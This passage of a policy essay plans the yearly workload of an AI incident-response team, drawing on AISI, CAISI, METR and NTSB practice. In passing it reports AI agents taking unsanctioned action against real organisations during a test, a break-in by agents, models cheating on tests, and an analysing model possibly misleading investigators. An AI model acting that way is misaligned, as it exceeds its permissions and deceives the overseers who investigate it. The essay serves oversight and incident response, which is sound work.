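Testing is the obvious candidate for steady work because two governments already do it all year. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* gives the early rate in Britain, and by December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the total at more than 30 systems in two years, or about 15 a year, with little sign of growth. Over roughly the same time, AISI's technical staff rose from just over 30, in May 2024, to more than 100. The extra staff presumably tested each model more thoroughly, built tools and did research.

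CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about 27 a year, counting from November 2024, when the American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release test. Britain's total isn't strictly comparable because it counts systems, and a system may have more than one evaluation.

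Neither body publishes how many people work on each test. If CAISI had the forty people its budget could pay for, and they did nothing but evaluations, each evaluation would take about one and a half person-years. The real figure must be lower, since staff also write guidelines and manage agreements. NIST's page for the centre, updated on 30 September 2026, listed the team that assesses frontier models as not hiring.

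Testing does well on the second question and fairly well on the first. Testers run a model in a closed environment, read long records of what it did, and decide whether a strange result is a real ability, a trick or a fault in the test. They seldom interview anyone or work on a system that somebody else has damaged. They can get better access than the public. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI access to models with reduced or no safeguards, which is close to the access METR's investigators needed for their analysis.

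The weak point of model testing as steady work is that emergencies can interrupt it. Pre-release tests have a deadline, and the White House's voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a model. A major case that took a crew away for six weeks would use up that whole period. Tests after release and tests of downloadable models can wait. CAISI's agreements cover testing both before and after release.

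Test results are useful only if somebody can act on them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline, but was only peripherally involved in the government's decision. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Since then, NIST seems to have announced assessments of Chinese models only. Unpublished tests can still help developers fix faults, but they give a team little to show when legislators ask what it did in a quiet year.

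### Investigating and repeating incidents

Investigating small incidents is the steady work most like responding to an emergency. It can involve saving records, questioning engineers, reconstructing the sequence of events and choosing between possible causes, usually on recent systems. METR documented dozens of incidents at major AI companies in its risk report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. So far this is only a request, and an AI team has no duty like the NTSB's to take every case.

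A team that also tests models has another source of cases. If models cheat in every set of cyber tests, each set contains small cases that the team can investigate without anyone's permission, and it already holds all the records. Occasionally a case is more serious. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report, changed the security of its tests, and in October published an analysis of why the model, Claude Mythos 5, had behaved that way.

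That must have been excellent practice in diagnosis, but weaker practice in dealing with an uncooperative company, because AISI was investigating itself. For the same reason, its conclusions deserve an outside check, much as the NTSB wouldn't leave an airline to decide why its own aircraft crashed. Cases from a team's own tests can keep its technical skills fresh, but the team also needs to work on some cases at other organisations.

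Repeating a past incident means rebuilding the situation in a closed environment and running newer models through it to see whether they fail in the same way. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra seem to be an example. After seeing an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in its own incident, AISI tested how often another company's new model would try one.

This work does well on almost every question. People can pause it for six weeks, and the only loss is that the model is less new. Developers can use the result to see whether an old fault has come back, and the team gets the measurement of h described earlier. The work also keeps a library of exercises up to date.

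Going back to the original model is harder. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to a model when the company retires it. It has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make old models available again. OpenAI may sell dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date. A response team could ask both companies now for a standing right to use retired models in investigations. Until it gets that right, it has about a year to do any repeat that needs the original model.

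Repeating an incident carries its own risk, because the team deliberately puts a capable model in a situation where one has already misbehaved. AISI's experience with a routine test suggests that the closed environment needs as much care as the experiment.

### Sorting incident reports

Triage means reading reports as they arrive, judging how serious each is and deciding which to follow up. It resembles the surveillance that EIS officers do, and two laws now require some of the reports it would depend on.

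California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

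In the EU, developers that have signed the Commission's code of practice promise a first report within two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duty to report since August 2026.

A team can't yet plan its workload around either law. California's first public summary, which will be anonymised, isn't due until 2027, and the EU doesn't seem to have published a count. The definitions are so narrow that there could be only a handful of reports a year. Those reports go to an emergency office in Sacramento and a regulator in Brussels, so a response team elsewhere would see them only through a sharing agreement. A team could start its own voluntary reporting channel for less serious events, but it would then have to deal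 with false alarms, as the health department in the leptospirosis example did.

Triage is useful and gives practice in judging thin evidence, but it takes little technical skill and could never fill a responder's year. Somebody has to do it every working day, and the duty crew is a natural choice because its members must be reachable anyway. The next crew takes over when the duty crew is called away.

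### Research

Research can be the easiest work to interrupt but also the least like emergency work. Much of what AISI publishes, such as its October 2026 study of whether filtering training data makes biological models safer, would do little for a responder's skills. Work on evaluation methods does more, because responders would use the resulting tools in an emergency, and methods stay useful longer than findings about any one model. In 2026 AISI released two such tools: Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their reading of it against the transcript, and optstop, which ends a test once its result is precise enough.

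The best questions to study come from past responses, as they did for UK-PHRST. METR's investigators left several unanswered, including whether the agents' behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. But they did their analysis on OpenAI's premises, and they note in some footnotes that they had already left when they wanted to confirm a detail. The NTSB could study 23 years of pilots' test results because the government held the records. An AI team that doesn't negotiate the right to keep copies of the files will finish each case with only a report, and won't be able to do a safety study.

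### How the tasks compare

| Task | Emergency skills | Current models | Same access and tools | Can stop at once | Useful to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Some | Yes | Largely | No | Yes, if anyone acts on it |
| Testing after release | Some | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Small cases at other organisations | Nearly all | Usually | Yes, if the company cooperates | Once the evidence is safe | Yes |
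| Small cases from the team's own tests | Most, except dealing with outsiders | Yes | Largely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Repeating past incidents | Reproducing and explaining a failure | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Triage | Judgement on little evidence | Indirectly | No | Only if the next crew takes over | Yes |
| Research on methods | Some | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Small cases at other organisations should come first, but their number depends on companies and legislators. Repeats are the best way to fill the remaining time because the team controls how many it does. Testing after release comes next, and it generates work of the other two kinds. Testing before release is valuable to the public, but it suits people who aren't on call. The invented team would have to give it to crews that aren't on duty or to colleagues who never deploy, as the NTSB does with its researchers.

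### Dependence on developers

All of this depends on the cooperation of companies, which can refuse. METR took no payment from OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but it accepted free computing, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on the report's LessWrong copy wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" instead, by law if necessary.

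Steady testing could make this worse, because a team that needs next month's model from a company has a reason to go easy on the company over this month's incident. But routine contact probably made the July investigation possible. OpenAI let in people who had worked with its internal models that spring, and they were on site within hours of signing. A team without that contact might have spent August negotiating access.

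The NTSB also relies on companies' engineers, but it has legal powers and writes the conclusions itself. Without those powers, an AI team can reduce its dependence on companies in smaller ways. It can do much of its testing on released and downloadable models, which doesn't require companies' goodwill, and pay for its own computing. It can also have one person negotiate access and another write the findings. These measures help reduce bias but can't make a company hand over its records, so there is still a case for giving the team legal power to obtain them.

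### Crowded release dates

AI models are released at uneven intervals. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released seven language models between them, five of them from the 22nd to the 29th. A team required to test each one would have had no time that week for drills or small cases. Testing might also tie up responders when incidents are more likely, if new models fail in new ways soon after release, though nobody seems to have checked whether incidents cluster then.

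Thorough testing is also taking longer. AISI found in 2026 that giving agents more computing time changes how capable they appear, so a short test can understate what a model can do. Testing will expand to occupy all of a team's staff, as casework did at the NTSB in the 1990s. A fixed limit on each responder's testing hours is cruder than setting priorities case by case, but much easier to defend to a minister who wants a quick result. The team can also skip minor versions and look at a sample of them later.

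### Letting AI do the analysis

METR's investigators could not have read the evidence themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take nearly 40 working years.

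The agents made mistakes that a careful person would mostly have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which made bad behaviour look more innocent. The model doing the analysis was one of the two that took part in the break-in, and the investigators say they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

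A responder who spends the year accepting AI-written summaries could end up like the pilots in Casner's study, who often failed to check a faulty instrument against another. A team can protect the skill of checking by building it into routine cases. If someone draws 30 claims at random from an AI-written analysis and traces each to the original record, they have a 96% chance of catching at least one error when 10% of the claims are wrong, and a 79% chance when 5% are. Each check also makes them read raw logs. Going back to fully manual work would prepare the team for an emergency that no longer exists.

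Two people could work some small cases separately, one with AI help and one without, and then compare their answers. This is practical only when the records are short. Over a year or two, the comparisons would show whether the unaided responders are getting slower or missing more, and whether the aided ones are still catching the AI's errors.

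## A year's workload worked through for an AI team of 24

This section uses the invented team of 24 responders, in three crews of eight, to show how these tasks might fit into one year. Most of the figures are assumptions, which a real team would replace with its own records within a few months.

### Dividing the hours

A year of 52 weeks at 40 hours is 2,080 hours. Leave, public holidays and illness take about seven weeks, and meetings, staff reviews and paperwork perhaps another five. That leaves 1,600 working hours per person, or 38,400 for the team, not counting the director and support staff.

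Three major cases, each taking eight people for six weeks at 45 hours a week, use 6,480 hours, or 17% of the team's hours for the year. The length of a case is the least certain of these assumptions. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. If each case took twelve weeks, the same three would use 34%.

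A first draft divides the rest into 30% for model testing, 25% for small cases, 12% for studies, 10% for learning and tool upkeep, and 6% for exercises. The small-case hours cover 48 cases of 200 hours each. With three people on each case, every responder works on six a year. The testing hours cover 24 tests of 480 hours each. With four people on each test, every responder works on four a year.

Two hundred hours for a small case seems reasonable. The NTSB's aviation office issues 11 to 12 reports a year per staff member, or about 140 hours per report if each person works 1,600 hours a year. That average covers accidents ranging from minor aircraft damage to those involving airliners.

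### Comparing the draft with the practice intervals

Six small cases a year is one every two months, which is within the three-month limit for diagnosis and careful technical procedures. But three people on a case will usually divide the work. One rebuilds the timeline, another reproduces the failure and tests explanations, and the third questions the engineers. If they take turns from case to case, each person does each job only twice a year, or once every six months. Major cases add little practice, since each crew expects only one a year. Model tests don't reliably provide the missing practice either, because a test that runs smoothly leaves no failure to explain.

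The simplest remedy is to move 5% of the hours from testing to short repeats of past incidents. A colleague reruns an old incident on a current model, changes one detail so that the known answer no longer fits, and gives the records to two people. Each works alone for 15 hours to rebuild the timeline and name the cause. The colleague spends ten hours preparing the records and marking the answers. Each repeat takes 40 hours in total, so the team can do 48 a year, enough for everyone to investigate four. To make time for them, the team runs 20 model tests a year instead of 24.

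Interviewing is harder to fix. If half of the small cases are at other organisations and each involves four interviews, the team does 96 a year. Shared equally, that gives each person one every three months, but the aim is monthly feedback on real work. Monthly practice for everyone would need 288 interviews, or 72 outside cases, and the team can't make companies offer that many. Training nine interviewers, three in each crew, makes more sense, and each would do about 11 a year. A supervisor who spends two hours reviewing each recording needs 192 hours a year, which can come from the learning budget.

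The first draft also left out triage, which takes one person a little over half of each working day, or about 3% of the team's hours. The revised plan takes this time from the hours set aside for studies.

| Work | First draft | Revised plan | Hours per person, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major cases | 17% | 17% | 270 |
| Model testing | 30% | 25% | 400 |
| Small cases | 25% | 25% | 400 |
| Short repeats of past incidents | None | 5% | 80 |
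| Studies | 12% | 9% | 144 |
| Triage | None | 3% | 48 |
| Learning and tool upkeep | 10% | 10% | 160 |
| Exercises | 6% | 6% | 96 |

The 96 hours of exercises happen to equal the yearly minimum for mine rescue teams. Of these, 64 would cover a one-hour drill every month, two surprise call-outs of two hours each, and two three-day exercises with the whole crew. The other 32 would go to writing and marking exercises for colleagues. With the repeats, learning and tool upkeep, the total is 336 hours, close to the roughly 350 that Southern Nuclear's operators spend in training.

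The plan depends on a supply of small cases that doesn't exist yet. If companies offered ten outside cases a year instead of 24, the nine interviewers would get about four interviews each. The team would then have to rely on staged interviews, with retired engineers playing the company's staff.

### What stops when a crew leaves

Each crew is on duty for four weeks and then off for eight. While on duty, it takes only work it can interrupt. The crew that has just come off duty runs the pre-release tests, because it is furthest from its next turn. Each test takes four testers 120 hours apiece, or about three working weeks, so it fits within the 30 days that the White House's voluntary scheme allows.

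When the duty crew leaves, the next crew goes on duty the same day. The departing crew's work stops in this order:

| Order | Work | What happens to it | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies and short repeats | Stop at once, with a one-page note on progress | Nobody |
| 2 | Tests of released models | Stop when the current run ends | Nobody |
| 3 | Small cases with the evidence safe | Pause for up to eight weeks | A colleague tells the company about the delay |
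| 4 | Small cases with evidence still at risk | Continue until the evidence is safe | The investigator from another crew |
| 5 | Triage | Continues without a break | The new duty crew |

The fourth row works only if one of the three people on each small case comes from a different crew from the other two. For the same reason, UK-PHRST's projects needed a second leader who stayed at home.

The people left behind also have to drop some work, since they take over triage and some cases. They should drop studies first, then tests of released models, then pre-release tests of minor versions. They can postpone a three-day exercise once, if they set the new date straight away. The monthly drill still goes ahead, because cancelling it would save only an hour.

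### What a new model sets off

If three developers each release a main model every two months, the team faces 18 releases a year. Each could trigger the same short routine:

1. On the first day, two people check that the team's tools still work with the new model. Developers sometimes remove settings that responders rely on, as Anthropic did with temperature.
2. Within a week, they rerun ten past incidents on it and check a sample of the results by hand.
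3. They write a one-page note for the whole team and replace any practice fault that the new model no longer shows.
4. The manager then chooses between a full test, a smaller one and no test.

At 60 hours per release, the routine takes 1,080 of the 3,840 hours a year set aside for learning and tool upkeep, which leaves 115 hours per person. The reruns also update the team's estimate of how fast its knowledge goes out of date.

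If five models arrive in a week, as in September 2026, the routine takes 300 hours, or about a week for one crew. Full tests of all five would take 2,400 hours, or seven and a half weeks for a crew doing nothing else. The manager should first run full tests on the two models whose reruns differed most from their predecessors'.

### Two cases at once

Overlapping cases are normal for this team. If cases arrive independently, average three a year and last six weeks each, the chance that at least two overlap in a given year is about 49%. Clusters of related incidents would raise that chance.

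Suppose two cases start on the same day. Sixteen people leave, and the third crew of eight stays home with about 1,480 hours of working time over the six weeks. The revised plan calls for about 3,680 hours of steady work in an average six weeks, so the crew can do about 40% of it. Triage takes about 130 hours, securing evidence for the five or six new small cases expected in that time takes perhaps 330, and finishing one pre-release test takes up to 480. The remaining 540 hours or so can go to drills and the most urgent open cases, and all other work has to wait.

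This adds little to the team's workload over the whole year, because the plan already sets aside hours for three major cases. But it is hard on the third crew, which is on call for all six weeks, or for eight if the returning crews get two weeks off call to recover.

The main danger is a third case, which has a 29% chance of arriving in any given six weeks, even without clustering. If the whole third crew goes, nobody is left to read incoming reports, which could describe the same fault spreading to other companies. The team could decide beforehand to send four people to a third case and keep the other four back to read reports. It could also agree which outside experts to call.

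### Quiet years and busy years

Having too few major cases is as likely as an overlap. The team has a 47% chance of no major case in any three months and a 20% chance of one or none in a whole year. In such a year, at least 4,320 of the reserved hours go unused. To avoid this, a manager can release the reserve a quarter at a time. If three months pass without a major case, the manager moves 1,620 hours to a list of work that is ready to start, such as small cases that have waited too long. Those hours are enough for eight small cases.

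Nine major cases a year would use 19,440 hours, or 51% of the team's time. On average, one of the three crews would be away at any time. By the Erlang formula, no crew would be free for about 7% of new cases, or for 21% if one crew were always resting. Triage, exercises, learning and tool upkeep would still take 7,300 hours. That would leave less than half of the time planned for testing, small cases, repeats and studies.

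Such a team is a full-time investigation office, no longer on standby. Each member would still have a 47% chance of going three months without a major case, so the team couldn't safely cancel its drills. If major cases take more than a third of the team's hours for two quarters in a row, the manager needs more people or fewer cases.

With hiring alone, bringing nine cases back down to 17% of the hours would take 72 people, three times the present team. Smaller investigations would help more. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took at most 12 person-weeks, or 540 hours. If six of the nine cases got an investigation of that size and the other three got a full crew, they would take 9,720 hours, or 25% of the present team's time.

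The team would then need a public rule for choosing, and the NTSB has one for highway crashes that would also suit AI incidents. According to GAO's 2023 report on the agency's management, officials consider whether the safety issue is national, whether it involves new technology or a problem already on the agency's priority list, whether an investigation could lead to change, and whether staff are available.

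The law requires the NTSB to investigate every fatal railway accident, but it lacks the staff to do so and expects little safety benefit from investigating some of them. It must therefore list each year the accidents it was required to investigate but didn't, and give its reasons. GAO counted 8,958 from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, almost all on railways, where fatal accidents include trespassers killed on the tracks. A similar list from an AI team would let legislators see what more the team could do with a larger budget.

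### Checking that the team is ready

The hours budget shows only how much practice the manager intended. Five checks show whether people are getting it:

| Check | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Case log for each person | Date, skill used, model involved, who reviewed the work | Anyone past the interval for a skill |
| Work on current models | Share of the last quarter's hands-on hours spent on models under six months old | Below half |
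| Time to deploy | Hours until the crew is ready, and hours until it has its first evidence | Either one getting longer |
| Unannounced tests | Results of call-outs and short repeats | The same mistake twice |
| Skills inventory | Who can do what, and how well | Fewer than two people in a crew with a skill |

Under the revised plan, the team would pass the second check even if every small case involved an older model, since testing and repeats make up 480 of each person's 880 hands-on hours, or 55%. The threshold shouldn't be much higher, because developers keep many models in service for a year or more and an emergency could involve any of them.

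Time to deploy needs two measurements, one of how long the team takes to get ready and one of how long it takes to get access, because equipment is rarely what delays an AI investigation. METR's investigators started promptly once they had terms with OpenAI, but by then the break-in was weeks old. Timing only the team's preparation would have missed that delay. Once a year, someone could call a company that has a standing agreement with the team, ask for a harmless set of records, and time how long they take to arrive.

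The inventory's warning level of two people is based on how often a crew would lack a skill because of absences. If each person is unavailable 15% of the time through leave or illness, a crew with one specialist lacks that skill 15% of the time, and a crew with two lacks it about 2% of the time.

Some of the skills to list can come from federal guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices include collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying containment before agents resume work. Only one of the ten concerns the readiness of the organisation and its staff. A government team would also have to add skills such as questioning another organisation's engineers.

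### The NTSB's missing inventory

The NTSB has trained investigators for more than half a century, but in 2023 it had no consolidated inventory of its staff's skills. Officials told GAO that office directors and supervisors knew what their own people could do, and acknowledged that this needed to be written down so other offices could use it. A supervisor's memory may be enough in a quiet week, but it is less useful when an agency has to draw people from several offices for one crash, and it is lost when the supervisor retires.

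In 2022 the agency surveyed its staff and held listening sessions, but these covered training for new transport technology, not the full range of skills investigators need. They also left out the technical writers and editors, whose work the agency classes as critical. The agency had done better a decade earlier, when it defined the skills for its main occupations and asked employees to rate their proficiency.

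GAO also found that the NTSB couldn't properly use its data on staff time. Employees recorded their hours against each investigation, and managers used these records for some budgeting and to compare investigations with and without site visits. But a working group found in 2021 that staff had to extract the data by hand, which made them impractical for assigning work. The agency had built a system for labour costs in 2011 and written a strategy for using it in 2014. Salaries and benefits for investigations and related work made up more than two-thirds of its budget, so it couldn't easily see where most of its money went.

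Three years later, GAO's page on the report shows five of its six recommendations as still open and one, on security training, as closed. In June 2025 the NTSB told GAO that it had an agreement with the federal personnel office to analyse the NTSB's workforce and set staffing levels. In March 2026 it sent GAO documents about its new data platform, and GAO was still assessing them. NTSB's *Draft Fiscal Years 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), dated 12 May, lists three of the five open recommendations as addressed, but GAO had not closed them. The agency's managers do now have dashboards that show investigations and workloads.

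A team of 24 can avoid these problems with little effort if it starts early. Recording time under eight codes, one for each line of the plan, would take each person perhaps five minutes a week. The inventory could be a single page. Both are harder to introduce after ten years, when each office has its own system.

### Measures that are too easy to pass

A check is of little use if the team can pass it without being ready. The NTSB reported that it met or exceeded all 13 of its measures for fiscal year 2024. One target in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) was to train 25% of new investigators in the agency's methods. It trained 19 of 22, or 86%, and the other three had joined too late in the year. The agency could have met this target with three-quarters of its new investigators untrained, so the target was too low to reveal a problem.

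Another target allowed each office no more than two investigations over two years old. Aviation had four. The summary table marks the measure as met, but the text attributes aviation's miss to the number of cases per person, delayed tests and complex investigations. NTSB's *FY 2025 – FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) raised aviation's limit to five for 2025, and the agency reported that it met the new target. The 2026 limit is much stricter and allows no regional aviation case to pass 18 months.

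The NTSB's measure for new technology has a different weakness. To meet it, office directors, their deputies and the managing director each had to complete one course on the subject in 2025. Leaders who understand automated vehicles will probably make better decisions, but completing a course doesn't show that any investigator could examine such a vehicle after a crash. A better measure for an AI team would be whether a responder found the cause in the latest short repeat.

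### Early signs that the plan is failing

If a small case takes ten weeks, a team handling 48 a year will have about nine open at any time. The team would have reason to stop taking new cases if the backlog stayed at fourteen or more for two months, or if any case had been open for more than six months.

The NTSB started tracking the age of its open investigations in fiscal year 2024, when the average was 245 days. It had 1,323 open at the end of September 2024, about half the number its 22-month average duration from 2020 would imply, so cases now seem to move faster. The number of old cases is a safer guide than the average age, because new cases pull the average down. If nine open cases average 100 days and six more arrive in a week, the average drops to 60 days while the backlog grows by two-thirds.

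The manager should record every exercise that a crew postpones, and why, because a record of only the exercises held will look respectable even if one crew has missed all of them. Two postponements in a row by the same crew are a warning, whatever the reason. Exercises would probably be the first thing to slip, as training was at UK-PHRST.

**Staff loss.** In fiscal year 2025 the NTSB lost 58 employees, about 13% of its staff, and hired 34. At that rate the AI team would lose three people a year. If each post stays empty for six months, the team loses 2,400 hours, slightly more than its whole allowance for exercises.

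Some departures can be predicted. According to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, about 25% of its staff could retire within a year and 40% within five. An AI team will probably be younger and lose people to companies rather than to retirement, so its manager should look for skills that only one person has, where that person has had outside offers. The team should train a second person in those skills before the first one resigns.

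**Work kept only to please funders** is the hardest failure to spot because everyone looks busy. A minister may like to announce how many models the team has tested, so the team tests more each year in the same number of hours. The 9,600 hours needed for 20 thorough tests are also enough for 32 tests of 300 hours, but these shorter tests might miss what a model can do with more time.

Each year the manager can ask the people who received each result what they did with it. If nobody can name a decision it changed, and the work doesn't give responders practice they need, the team should pause that work for three months and see who complains. If only the funder's press office complains, the team can offer it something that takes less work, such as a yearly summary of closed cases.
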